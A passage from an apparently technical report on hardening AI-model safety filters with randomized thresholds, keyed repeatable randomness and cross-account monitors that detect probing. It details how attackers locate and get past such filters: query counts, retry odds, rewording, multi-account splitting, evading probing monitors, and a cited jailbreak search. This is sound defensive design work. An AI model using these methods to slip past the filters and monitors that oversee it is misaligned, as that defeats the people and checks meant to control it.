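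A prober doesn't have to work at the centre, though. Near the edges of a linear band the answers are almost always the same, so the rare exception is very informative. At a score of 61, locating the request to 0.1 point takes about 1,900 submissions, instead of 10,000 at the centre. The raised cosine avoids this weakness because its slope flattens towards the edges at exactly the rate needed to cancel the falling noise. The information per submission is therefore π² ÷ *w*² at every score in the band. For a width of 20, the same precision takes about 4,050 submissions at any score.

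The raised cosine has the lowest peak Fisher information of any curve that rises from 0 to 1 over a given width, though the patent doesn't derive this. If the blocking chance is written as *p* = sin²θ, where θ is an angle, the Fisher information simplifies to 4 times the square of θ's slope. θ has to climb from 0 to π/2 across the band, so its average slope is fixed, and its steepest slope must be at least that average. The peak information is therefore lowest when θ climbs at a constant rate, which produces the raised cosine. The linear band gives a prober less information than the raised cosine between about 62.3 and 77.7, and more outside that range.

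The step shape performs worst because its jump at the top of the band is as sharp as a fixed threshold. A prober who repeats each of the ten search queries up to seven times finds the top in at most 70 submissions, with only a small risk of error. Inside the band the slope is zero, so a prober learns only that the score lies somewhere in the band.

Deterrence favours a different curve from secrecy. In the earlier example, Roussillon and Loiseau's formula gives no blocks at a score of 59 and a 50% chance of a block at 69. Halfway between them, where the attack might be worth 7, it gives a 33% chance, more than the 25% that a straight line would give. So in a band meant to deter, the chance of a block should climb fastest at the bottom, where the raised cosine is flattest. A designer has to decide whether the band is for deterrence or secrecy.

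For most misuse of an AI model, the number of submissions needed to locate the threshold matters less than the number needed to get a request past it. The band increases only the first number. Placing a request that scores 70 to within 0.1 point takes 10,000 submissions, but getting it through takes two on average. Even a request that scores 79 gets through in 20 on average. The fixed filter with the same number of false positives would block both requests every time.

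### What the defender gives up in detection

Watermark researchers then disagreed for a decade about whether the benefits of randomness outweighed its drawbacks. Venkatesan and Jakubowski were optimistic in *Randomized Detection for Spread-Spectrum Watermarking* (2005). Their detector used random subsets of the picture rather than a random band. It checked for the watermark in many secret subsets, each with 1.25% of the marked values, and reported the median result.

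In their tests, an attacker tried to guess 10 of the hidden values at once, which takes at most 1,024 tries. The average over all subsets revealed the correct guess, but the median didn't change. The median began to change only at about 32 values, and trying every combination of 32 takes over four billion tests. They concluded that randomisation was "a necessary tool" against such attacks.

Maha El Choubassi and Pierre Moulin, then at the University of Illinois, were more doubtful. In *On the fundamental tradeoff between watermark detection performance and robustness* (2006), they proposed their own random detector and found that it resisted probing better but detected watermarks less well. They then quantified a similar trade-off in *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*. There, the designer first publishes the scoring rule, and the prober then chooses the most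 informative test signals. As in the previous section's games, the designer assumes that the prober knows everything except the secret, which here is the watermark.

They measured how much a prober can learn by Fisher information and how well the defender detects by the error exponent. The error exponent is the rate at which the detector's errors disappear as the signal gets longer. If the exponent is β and the signal has *n* values, the chance of an error is at most e^(−*n*β). The scoring rule that detects best differs from the one that leaks the least information to a prober, so the designer can give up some detection to slow probing.

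| Scoring rule | Error exponent | Prober's information | Tests needed, compared with the best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for detection | 0.00699 | 3,183 | 1 |
| Slightly altered | 0.00693 | 1,204 | 2.6 times |
| More strongly altered | 0.00658 | 411 | 7.7 times |

The first step is well worth taking, since it removes 62% of the prober's information and lowers the exponent by less than 1%. The second step removes 87% and lowers the exponent by about 6%. The effect of that 6% reduction depends on the length of the signal. With 1,000 values, the ceiling on the error rate rises from 0.09% to 0.14%. With 10,000 values, it becomes about 60 times as high, but both ceilings are too small for the difference to matter in practice.

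These figures come from changing the scoring rule, not the width of a random band, so they shouldn't be used to estimate how much detection a given band would lose. A designer can still use the same method, comparing the loss in detection with the information a prober gains under each candidate design, and looking for the point where giving the prober less information starts to reduce detection substantially. The results also suggest that a designer can slow probing by altering the scorer itself, without randomizing any responses.

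El Choubassi and Moulin (2009), in *On Reliability and Security of Randomized Detectors Against Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, built a family of random detectors with an enormous number of possible random choices. They then gave a general procedure for breaking any such detector, which reduces it to an equivalent fixed detector and attacks that instead. They found that the random detector inherits the weaknesses of its fixed equivalent, contrary to what they call the "prior belief" that randomising was the ultimate answer.

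A random band's fixed equivalent is the score at which the filter blocks half the time. Each answer is random, but the odds behind it are not, so a prober who collects enough answers can recover the odds and find that score. The 10,000 submissions only delay the prober, and they need to be made just once if the band stays where it is.

### Noise in image classifiers

Machine-learning researchers tried the same idea between about 2019 and 2023, mostly on classifiers that label photographs. In this work, the attacker makes small changes to a photograph until the classifier mislabels it, submitting variants to learn which changes help. The classifiers are old and small, but no later work gives such detailed figures.

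In *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019), Khan, Khan and colleagues added random noise to the probabilities that a classifier returned, which is similar to the patent's method of adding a random number to the score. They calculated how much noise a prediction can take before the chance of a wrong label exceeds a limit that the operator sets. More confident predictions can take more noise. The noise reduced the success of attacks that only saw the outputs, even when the attacker averaged repeated answers, but an attacker with full access to the model got round the noise by averaging over a small number of samples. In their analysis, as in the calculation for the band, averaging reduces the variance only in proportion to the number of answers.

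*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) compares adding noise to the input photograph with adding it inside the network, at levels that lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points. Without an attack, one of the networks, VGG19, labelled 96% of a set of small photographs correctly with no noise and about 95% with either kind. After an attack with 10,000 submissions per photograph, it labelled 0.1% correctly with no noise, 27% with noise on the input and 58% with noise inside the network.

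The attacker then adapted by sending each variant ten times and averaging the answers. With the same 10,000 submissions, the 27% fell to 3% and the 58% fell to 23%. The attacker made a tenth as many changes to each photograph but did far more damage, because it based each change on reliable answers. Any test of a random filter that leaves out this kind of attacker will overstate how well the filter works.

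That attacker could see scores as well as labels. Users of an AI service usually see only whether the filter blocked them. *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting closer to this, in which attackers see only the final label. It describes a case in which adding noise to every input raised robustness by almost 13 points but lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 30, which no service could accept.

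They improved this by adding noise only when the classifier's confidence was low. An attacker searching for the boundary between two labels has to pass through the region where the classifier is unsure, while most ordinary photographs fall outside it. With noise added to every photograph, the classifier labelled 65% of ordinary photographs correctly and withstood 60% of attacks. With somewhat weaker noise, added only when confidence was below 80%, it labelled 94% correctly and withstood 59% of attacks.

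Each robustness figure is based on 100 photographs, so a gap of a few points may be chance. The defence hardly helped on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The undefended classifier already withstood 97% of the attacks that Zimmer and colleagues used to test the noise. The strongest noise lowered that to 91% and reduced accuracy from 81% to 76%.

A random band affects fewer legitimate users than randomising every decision would, because it randomises only near the threshold, where a prober has to send requests and most legitimate users don't. A request that scores 10 or 95 gets the same decision every time. In the example filter, 6,000 legitimate requests in a million score between 60 and 80, and only those might get a different decision if sent again.

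Search methods designed for noisy classifiers exist, and the one that Zimmer and colleagues used against random noise is among them.

### Tests on text and language-model filters

Few studies have tested random thresholds on text or language-model filters, even in 2025 and 2026. Research on image-style attacks continues. For example, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) deals with attackers who can see a model's scores. The closest work on text adds noise to the words rather than to the threshold.

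Noise is harder to add to text than to pictures because changing words can change what a sentence means, while a photograph with slightly altered pixels still shows the same thing. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) describes the usual substitutes, which are swapping words for synonyms or blanking some out and having a language model fill the gaps. These methods work on letters and words but are hard to apply to whole sentences, and the paper lists accuracy as one of their weaknesses.

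Most of this work also uses randomness to make answers steadier, whereas a random band makes them less steady on purpose. For example, *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) describes SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote over the results to get a steadier answer. Evidence for one approach is therefore of little use in judging the other.

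Smoothing does at least allow guarantees. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applied it to safety detectors built on two language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, and proved how many tokens (words or pieces of words) an attacker could replace without changing the verdict. The average was about 2 tokens for the GPT-4o detector, with replacements allowed anywhere in the prompt, and about 6 for the Llama detector, with replacements allowed only in a set region. These guarantees don't cover an attacker who rewrites a request from scratch, because that changes far more tokens.

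The newest defences are based on diffusion models, which learn to restore damaged data. These defences damage the input at random and then repair it, in the hope of removing whatever the attacker put in. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, lists three for text classifiers and one for models that handle text and images. It found no published diffusion-based attack adapted to any of the four, and calls the defences "unaudited in the sense that matters most". Such an audit can change the results a lot. One defence for image classifiers held against the standard attack but lost more than half its strength once the attacker averaged the answers.

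The figure of 10,000 submissions for a language-model filter with a random band is calculated from an invented example. Before relying on such a figure, a designer would have to measure it on the real filter, with a tester who knows the shape of the band and can send the same request as often as the service allows.

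## Making the random answer fresh or repeatable

The random band in the previous section uses fresh randomness, meaning the filter makes a new draw at every submission. An identical request can therefore get a different answer, and a harmful request that scores 70 gets past the filter in two tries on average. A filter can instead use repeatable randomness, computing the draw from the request and a secret key, so an identical request always gets the same answer.

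### What ten retries achieve

A harmful request that scores 75 in the linear band from 60 to 80 has a 0.75 probability of being blocked. With fresh randomness, the chance that at least one of *n* submissions gets through is 1 − 0.75ⁿ. With repeatable randomness, the chance stays at 0.25 however many times the same request is submitted.

| Times the same request is sent | Fresh randomness | Repeatable randomness | Fixed threshold of 70 |
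|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 44% | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 76% | 25% | 0% |
| 10 | 94% | 25% | 0% |

Fresh and repeatable randomness are equally strict on the first try, but by the tenth, fresh randomness gives almost no protection. Repeatable randomness lets the same one in four such requests through on every try, while the fixed filter lets none through.

Fresh randomness does help legitimate users who try again. The band blocks 3,500 legitimate requests per million on the first try. If users sent all of these once more, about 1,000 would get through. With repeatable randomness, all 3,500 would stay blocked no matter how many times users sent them.

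But fresh randomness also makes the filter look erratic. In this example, about 0.2% of legitimate requests, or 2,000 in a million, would get a different answer if submitted again unchanged. This share, called the disagreement rate, is zero with repeatable randomness.

### The Nag Factor

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the weakness of fresh randomness the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking their parents for something until they get it. Their attacker sends the same input repeatedly and sees only the final answer. This is realistic when attempts take few resources and carry little risk, and a single success is very valuable.

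Suppose a random classifier gets a given input right with probability *p* on one try. If it draws fresh randomness each time, it is right on all *N* attempts with probability *p*ᴺ. A frozen classifier makes one draw and keeps it, so it is right on all *N* attempts with probability *p*. Since *p* is at most 1, *p*ᴺ can't be larger than *p*. Fresh randomness therefore never helps against repetition, and it hurts whenever the answer is uncertain. In the retry example, *p* is 0.75 and *p*¹⁰ is about 0.06.

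Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomized smoothing, which applies the majority vote described in the previous section to noisy copies of a picture. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test picture from CIFAR-10 and grouped the results into votes of various sizes. The frozen version used the same noise every time. The random version lost accuracy more slowly with larger votes, because they vary less. But at every size, including the 100 copies used in the original method, it was less robust than the frozen version against an attacker who kept trying.

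They also tested whether randomness helps against an attacker who has full knowledge of the model and uses it to calculate the most damaging change to a picture. For this they froze the noise in three defences:

- Randomized smoothing was about as robust frozen as random, once each vote included at least five copies.
- A defence that adds noise and then nudges the picture towards what the model considers typical performed almost identically in both versions.
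- DiffPure, which adds noise and has a diffusion model remove it, withstood the attack on 88% of pictures with random noise and on only 67% with frozen noise.

Lucas and colleagues conclude from the DiffPure result that most of its protection comes from the cleaning step, since the frozen version keeps about three quarters of it. That's fair, but a loss of 21 percentage points is still substantial. An attacker who knows the one noise pattern can tailor the change to it. Alternating between two patterns brought the figure back to 83%, and three patterns matched the fully random version. A filter could copy this by storing three draws for each request and using them in turn. A harmful request that scores 75 would then have a 58% chance of getting through within three tries, and further tries would not raise that chance.

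Freezing the noise also removes the guarantee that smoothing can otherwise provide, because an attacker may know the noise in advance. In the experiment, however, attacks were no more successful when the noise was frozen.

The paper's general advice is to avoid randomness wherever possible, but it covers attackers with full knowledge of the model, which users of an AI service lack. In *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found that random defences make attacks harder for people without that knowledge, because noise disrupts their search, but found no evidence that the defences work against attackers who have it. The Nag Factor applies to both groups, since resending a request takes no knowledge of the model.

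Taking a majority vote over many draws makes the answers steadier, but it can remove the protection. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that the protection shrinks as the answers become more consistent, and that a large enough vote returns the classifier to its undefended state. On the example filter, a vote over many draws would turn the band into a fixed threshold of 70. Repeatable randomness avoids this because the filter makes a single draw for each request and keeps it.

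Even attackers who see only answers can undo much of the benefit of fresh randomness. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) tested classifiers on five small datasets, including phishing websites and mouse movements that separate people from bots. The random version used the classifier's confidence as the probability of each answer, which lowered the attackers' success rate by 22.9% on average. The attackers then submitted every probe five times and kept only those that passed every time, which raised their success rate by 16.7%, to within about 5% of what they achieved against a classifier without randomness. With repeatable randomness, all five answers would have been the same, so resubmitting would not have helped.

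All of these experiments predate 2025 and used small classifiers. But the math of repeated attempts doesn't depend on the classifier, so it applies equally to current filters.

### How a keyed filter makes its draw

The Philips engineers saw the problem in their watermark detector and included a remedy in the same patent, *Device for optically scanning a record carrier*. Their improved detector uses the picture itself to compute a seed, the starting value that determines a random number generator's output. In their example, an attacker submits the same picture 100 times. Without the seed, the detector might find the watermark 90 times and miss it 10 times, so the attacker learns where in the band the picture lies. With the seed, it gives the same answer all 100 times. That answer has a 90% chance of being "found", but the attacker can't learn this figure by repeating the test.

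LinkedIn deployed a keyed version to hide whether a particular member clicked on an advertisement. It adds random noise to the click counts that advertisers see. Kenthapadi and Tran (2018), in *PriPeARL*, explain that fresh noise for each query would fail because an advertiser could repeat a query many times and average the answers. They also treat consistency as essential for honest customers, who expect yesterday's figure to be the same when they return to the page.

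The same method works for a filter, in four steps:

1. Normalise the request by removing differences that don't matter, such as capital letters and extra spaces.
2. Compute a keyed hash of the result. This is a function that turns a text and a secret key into a long number that looks random. The same text and key always produce the same number, and nobody without the key can predict it. LinkedIn's engineers suggest HMAC-SHA256, a standard function of this kind.
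3. Scale the number to a fraction *u* between 0 and 1.
4. Block the request if *u* is less than the blocking probability for its score.

Suppose the request that scores 75 has a *u* of 0.62. Since 0.62 is less than 0.75, the filter blocks it every time. If *u* were 0.81, it would pass every time. Equivalently, each request has its own threshold of 60 + 20*u*, which is 72.4 in the first case and 76.2 in the second.

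The key has to be secret. *MemGuard* (2019), which protects the privacy of a classifier's training data by sometimes adding noise to its answers, uses a hash with no key. Attackers can compute the random number themselves, and the defence relies on their not knowing the probability that it is compared with. That isn't enough for a filter, because anyone who knew the hash function could calculate which wordings have a favourable *u* before sending any of them.

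Repeatable randomness also makes the band harder to find. The 10,000 submissions in the previous section would have to be different requests that all score the same, and someone who can't see scores can't easily collect them.

The closest test on text is in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024), which studies statistical patterns that some language models leave in their choice of words. If the public can use a detector for the pattern, a forger can build up a text until the detector wrongly attributes it to the model. The paper tests a defense that adds noise, computed from the text and a secret key, to the detector's score. In the main test, the detector's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 97.2% and the forger's success rate fell from 98% to zero. However, the forger did not adapt to the noise, and according to the paper, a more elaborate attack with many more queries might still work.

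The noise stops the forger because every edited text gets a new draw, which hides the small effect of each edit. This result is less encouraging for a filter, because each new draw gives an attacker another chance to get a single harmful request through.

### What the draw should depend on

Hashing the account's identifier along with the request gives each user a separate draw for the same request, and adding the date gives everyone a new draw each day. The filter can also hash only the account or only the date. The table shows the chance that a request scoring 75 gets through at least once in ten attempts that differ in only one way.

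| The draw depends on | Same request resent | Ten rewordings | Ten accounts | Ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each submission (fresh) | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| The request | 25% | 94% | 25% | 25% |
| The request and the account | 25% | 94% | 94% | 25% |
| The request and the day | 25% | 94% | 25% | 94% |
| The account only | 25% | 25% | 94% | 25% |
| The day only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 94% |

(The rewordings are assumed to score 75 as well.)

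Leaving the account out of the hash protects against people who work together. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020), which describes a later LinkedIn system, points out that colluding analysts can't average their results because they all receive the same result. In a filter, however, a harmful wording that passes for one user passes for everyone, and users can share it. With the account in the hash, a shared wording works for only about one in four other accounts, but a person with ten accounts gets ten draws. Where accounts are free and the service is poor at detecting that several belong to one person or group, it is better to leave the account out.

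Hashing only the account gives each user a fixed personal threshold between 60 and 80, so rewording a request doesn't change the threshold. But the user can find that threshold with the ten-step search. The method is also unfair, because luck determines how many of a user's legitimate requests are blocked. The example filter blocks about 7,000 in a million for a user whose threshold is close to 60, and about 1,000 in a million for one whose threshold is close to 80.

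Hashing only the date gives everyone the same threshold until midnight, but a patient attacker can wait for a lenient day.

Chat services must also decide how much of a conversation counts as the request. If the filter hashes the whole conversation, the same message gets a new draw whenever anything before it changes, including when the user repeats it later in the conversation. If it hashes only the latest message, the draw is stable, but a short message such as "continue" has the same *u* in every conversation.

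### Rewording and coarser keys

Repeatable randomness does not protect against rewording when the draw depends on the request. Normalising the request before hashing removes only trivial differences, so a real change of wording still produces a new hash and therefore a new draw.

Designers of privacy systems have struggled with the same problem and have usually responded by restricting what people can ask. LinkedIn's partners reach the later system through interfaces that stop users from rephrasing a query slightly without changing its meaning. Diffix answers statistical questions about personal data with "sticky" noise. *Diffix-Birch* (2018) attaches noise to each condition in a question, so a condition gets the same noise in every question that includes it. But *When the signal is in the noise* (2018) found that differently worded questions about the same thing could draw new noise. According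 to *Diffix Elm* (2022), earlier versions took considerable effort to protect against the same question in different forms, while Elm limits its query language so that there is only one way to ask. A chatbot can't use this solution because it has to accept any text.

Alternatively, a coarser key makes similar requests share a draw. *MemGuard* rounds each input before hashing it, so that a slight change doesn't produce a new number. For text, the filter could hash a topic label or the number of a group of similar requests instead of the exact words. Rewording a harmful request then gives the same *u* as long as the request stays in its group, but a request near the edge of a group may move into a neighbouring one with a different draw.

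A coarser key distributes false positives more unevenly. Suppose a class of students asks questions about a disease that all score 65, where the filter blocks with probability 0.25. If the key covers the exact wording, a student who tries three wordings has only a 1.6% chance of having all three blocked. If it covers the topic and the account, about one student in four has every such question blocked and the rest have none blocked, though the average number of blocked questions is the same. If it covers only the topic, the filter blocks either the whole class or no one.

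The Philips patent also describes seeding the random number generator with the score, which is another kind of coarse key. If the filter rounds scores to whole points, all users share the same 20 random draws in the band from 60 to 80. Rewording a request doesn't change the outcome unless it changes the score. But the filter may pass every request that scores 75 and block every request that scores 72, and anyone who discovers this can exploit it until the key changes.

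### Changing the key

A service can't keep one key forever. Someone may leak it, and until it changes, the same legitimate users stay blocked and the same harmful requests keep getting through. Changing the key redraws the answer for every request in the band. On the example filter, about 2,000 legitimate requests in a million would get a different answer after each change. That is the same number as under fresh randomness, but the answers differ only when the key changes.

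Each change also gives an attacker another try. LinkedIn's later system computes its noise from the query, the date and a secret key, because its data can change daily. An analyst who repeats a query every day for a month therefore gets 30 different answers. LinkedIn set the noise so that averaging all 30 answers would reveal the true count only about 11% of the time.

A filter can't safely copy that schedule, because an attacker needs only one favourable draw, not a favourable average. If the key changes daily, a request that scores 75 and is submitted once a day has a 99.98% chance of getting through at least once in 30 days. If the key changes monthly, the chance is still 97% over a year's 12 draws. Unless the key leaks, a sensible time to change it is when the service retrains the filter, since the scores shift then anyway. Old keys are worth storing securely so the operator can replay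 past decisions.

### When the language model varies by itself

Even when a filter's answers are repeatable, the model behind it can respond differently to the same prompt each time. Language models usually choose each word at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. For 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the response changed at least once between refusing, partly complying and fully complying. Responses varied most for requests to reproduce copyrighted text and hardly at all for prompts about self-harm.

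This changes how much a repeatable filter is worth. Suppose the model complies with a certain harmful request one time in 20 when the filter lets it through, and the request scores 75. After ten submissions, the sender has got a harmful answer with probability 12% under fresh randomness and 10% under repeatable randomness. The two are so close because the model's refusals are the main obstacle. After 100 submissions, the figures are 72% and 25%. Repeatable randomness matters most against people who try many times, and against models that rarely refuse. (A limit on retries would help in both cases.)

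Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely word, doesn't remove all the variation. Larsen still saw changes on 5% to 12% of prompts, although some came from the model that judged the responses. tianpan.co's *The Non-Determinism Tax* (2026) describes a Thinking Machines test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load. A server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes one version of software that removes this effect. It builds on the Thinking Machines work and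 is for a widely available system that runs language models.

Many filters are also neural networks, so their scores can vary slightly for the same reason. If the draw depends on the request's text, this does little harm: a shift of 0.1 point would change the answer for about 30 legitimate requests in a million, roughly as many as with a fixed threshold of 70. If the draw depends on the unrounded score, as in one version of the patent, any change in the score produces an entirely new draw, so the filter unintentionally returns to fresh randomness.

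A filter that screens the model's answers has a similar weakness. The answer's wording will probably change with each attempt, so hashing the answer gives a new draw each time. Hashing the user's request instead keeps the draw the same, although the score will still vary with the answer's wording.

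## Recognising probing across many requests

Repeatable randomness leaves a determined sender able only to reword the request or use another account. Both take many requests, as do searching for a fixed threshold and averaging out fresh randomness. A filter can detect this pattern only if it stores information about earlier requests and uses it when it evaluates the next one. The pattern is often easier to recognise than any single request in it.

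### The trace that probing leaves

Probing produces many requests, and many of them are similar to one another and score close to the threshold. In the ten-step search against the example filter, seven of the ten requests score less than five points from the threshold of 70. Only 0.3% of legitimate requests score that close. A set of ten unrelated legitimate requests would include three or more such requests about three times in a million. A rule that reacts to the third such request would catch the search at its sixth request, when the prober has narrowed the threshold to an interval about 1.6 points wide.

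The filter has an advantage here because it has access to every score and the prober doesn't. But the estimate of three in a million depends on the ten requests being unrelated, and an honest user's requests are often related. If 30% of a toxicologist's requests scored between 65 and 75, the same rule would react to 62% of their batches of ten. Any rule that counts near-threshold requests has the greatest effect on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse.

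An attack on a real filter can leave a trace of very many queries. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that an automated search beat two leading filters using only whether each query was blocked. The search took 660,000 queries for one filter and 800,000 for the other, costing $330 and $210 respectively. It ran on accounts exempt from bans, and the study did not test strongly random filters.

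### Two tests from watermarking

Watermark researchers also worked on recognising probing. In *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks*, Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues call a detector "smart" if it can detect that someone is probing it and react. A random band isn't smart by that definition because it doesn't detect repeated queries.

Their solution is to add a second detector on top of the first, which stays unchanged. The second detector takes a batch of queries and decides whether they came from honest users or a prober. The designer first sets a limit on how often the detector may wrongly flag an honest batch, then looks for the rule that catches the most probing within that limit. This is like setting a filter's threshold for a given false positive rate, but for batches of requests.

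The closeness-to-the-boundary test checks for an unusual number of queries near the threshold. It assumes only that a prober has to send such queries to succeed, so it works against almost any search method. The example filter's rule is a simple version of this test.

The line-search test checks whether queries vary together. Honest queries in the watermarking model are statistically independent, whereas a prober who searches between two pictures sends a series of related blends of them. The detector calculates the covariance of every pair of queries and reacts when covariance across the whole batch is too high. This test is more powerful but covers only searches of this kind, although Tondi and colleagues note that virtually all known attacks on watermark detectors include one.

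Earlier work had shown that both tests need very few queries when the whole batch comes from a prober. The batch may also contain honest queries, either because several people use the detector or because the prober adds them as cover. Tondi and colleagues refined the line-search test for such mixed batches and found that it still worked reliably when very few of the queries came from the search. They also derived the conditions under which it should work. The test can be run without knowing who sent each query, because a batch from many users poses the same mathematical problem as one prober's padded batch.

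A simple count of near-threshold requests is more fragile. The ten-step search's seven near-threshold requests no longer stand out if they arrive among 1,000 requests instead of ten, because 1,000 unrelated legitimate requests include three near the threshold on average, and seven or more about 3% of the time. However, the extra requests make the search 100 times as long.

### The image-classifier systems

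Between 2020 and 2023, machine-learning researchers built similar monitors for image classifiers. The best known, Blacklight, reduced each image to a short fingerprint and looked for near-matches among earlier queries, since an attacker searching for a misclassified image submits long runs of almost identical images. Early results were good, but in 2023 Ryan Feng and colleagues showed that attackers could adapt to this whole family of defences, which they described as "not yet secure".

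This weakness applies to text too. A monitor that reacts when two requests are similar enough has its own threshold, and if it reacts visibly, a prober can search for that threshold as well. The designer therefore has to decide what the sender sees when the monitor reacts, just as with the filter itself.

### What to store about each user

A filter can keep a very small record if it only has to catch exact repeats. A filter with repeatable randomness already computes a keyed hash of every request, and storing that hash with the time and the account is enough to count how often someone resends the same text. To recognise rewordings, the filter has to store more, such as the text itself or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

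The designer also has to choose which requests to keep. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, compared several ways to do this for users who pursue a harmful goal through requests that each look innocent. The monitor's task is the same as in probing, though the misuse is slightly different, because it must judge a person from a long and mostly harmless history. They simulated users who made between 10 and 400 requests each. Some users made only legitimate requests, while others made a varying share of harmful ones.

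Keeping only a user's latest requests, up to about 100, worked when half of a harmful user's requests were harmful. It failed when harmless requests heavily outnumbered harmful ones, because the harmless requests pushed the harmful ones out of the record. The better method kept the 30 most suspicious requests from the user's whole history, and a language model judged the user from those.

The researchers measured the improvement by the area under the ROC curve. Judging users instead of single requests raised the area only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a small filter model that they had trained on examples of these attacks, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model. The method needs one extra model call and little storage. Harmless padding still raised false positives significantly for every classifier they tested.

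A record of the most suspicious requests also puts heavy users at a disadvantage. On the example filter, about 0.7% of legitimate requests score 60 or more, so a legitimate user who has sent 400 requests will have about three with such scores, while one who has sent ten will probably have none. A sensible rule therefore compares the number of suspicious requests with the total, or lets old ones expire, though either choice makes it easier for a patient prober to avoid detection.

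### Grouping similar requests from different accounts

A record for each user does nothing about a prober with many accounts. In May 2026, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, described a monitor that groups requests by resemblance, whichever account they come from. They built it for AI agents that write and run code, and it handles each request in four steps:

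1. An ordinary filter scores the request from 0 to 1.
2. The monitor computes an embedding and compares it with the centre of each existing group. The request joins the nearest group, or starts a new one if no centre is similar enough.
3. The group stores its most suspicious requests, without duplicates.
4. If the request looks suspicious but not bad enough to refuse outright, or if the group has collected enough evidence from other sessions, a language model reads the request alongside the group's most suspicious entries and allows or refuses it.

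There is enough evidence to review a group when its highest few scores add up to more than a set total and several entries each exceed a minimum score. Several moderately suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review, but one alarming request or a thousand bland ones can't. The researchers set these limits using data they kept separate from the test.

Comparing a request with a limited number of group centres is much faster than comparing it with every stored request, and only rare cases reach the language model. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

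In the test, the researchers hid simulated attacks, each spread over several accounts, in ordinary coding and chat traffic. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Legitimate conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Legitimate conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Judges each conversation alone | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Compares across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
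| 100 | Judges each conversation alone | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Compares across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Comparing across accounts helped at both levels, and the monitor also caught campaigns earlier. But the advantage shrinks as legitimate traffic grows, and misuse on a real service is probably much rarer than one conversation in 100. Even 1.47% is about 30 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's newest weapons filter flags, though the comparison is loose because only one of the figures counts conversations.

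Six testers, who could see all the monitor's scores and groupings, then attacked it for two months, making more than 100,000 attempts under 1,159 user names. They found two faults that any designer of such a record should expect. Related requests worded differently could fall into neighbouring groups and delay the review, so the final version checks a set of related groups instead of only the nearest. Ambiguous requests also stayed in memory too long and caused false positives, so the final version removes duplicates and shows the language model only the most suspicious entries.

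The exercise also produced the best evidence that probing leaves a trace monitors can use. The researchers had designed the monitor to catch attacks divided among accounts, but it also caught ordinary attempts to get past the safeguards, because testers reused variants of the same attempt under new names. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, while within a single conversation the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off.

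### Choosing the period and the count

The length of time a record covers matters as much as its contents. Suppose a service watches for requests within five points of the example filter's threshold, and reacts when an account sends a third in one day. A prober who sends two a day never triggers the rule and finishes the ten-step search in four days. The rule is far more effective with a random band, because the 10,000 submissions needed to locate a request within the band would take almost 14 years at that rate. Combining the two makes sense because the band increases the number of submissions a prober needs, and the record limits how many the prober can send each day without triggering a reaction.

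A prober with 100 accounts needs only 50 days, though, unless the service can link the accounts. Someone who wants only one success may never reach the count, since with a new random threshold for each request, a harmful request that scores 75 gets through within two tries 44% of the time.

Counting over a longer period closes some of these gaps, but the same limit then catches more honest users. An account that sends 1,000 legitimate requests a month would send about three that close to the threshold, so a limit of two a month would be too low to be useful. The limit has to grow with the period and with the account's volume. The service should set it using its own traffic, because the right number depends on how often honest users send runs of similar borderline requests. How the service responds when an account reaches the limit, from a delay to a lockout, is a separate decision.

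### When nothing links the accounts

All these methods need something that ties a prober's requests together, either a shared account or a resemblance that other users' requests lack. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks that have neither. The attacker uses accounts that the service can't link to one person or group, and legitimate users ask for the same things. A filter would rightly allow each answer by itself, and harm arises only when one person combines several of them.

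The theorem assumes a defender that sees every past request, knows exactly which accounts the service can link, has unlimited computing power, may use randomness, and can even know precisely what each request would provide. The only thing the defender doesn't know is who ends up with the answers.

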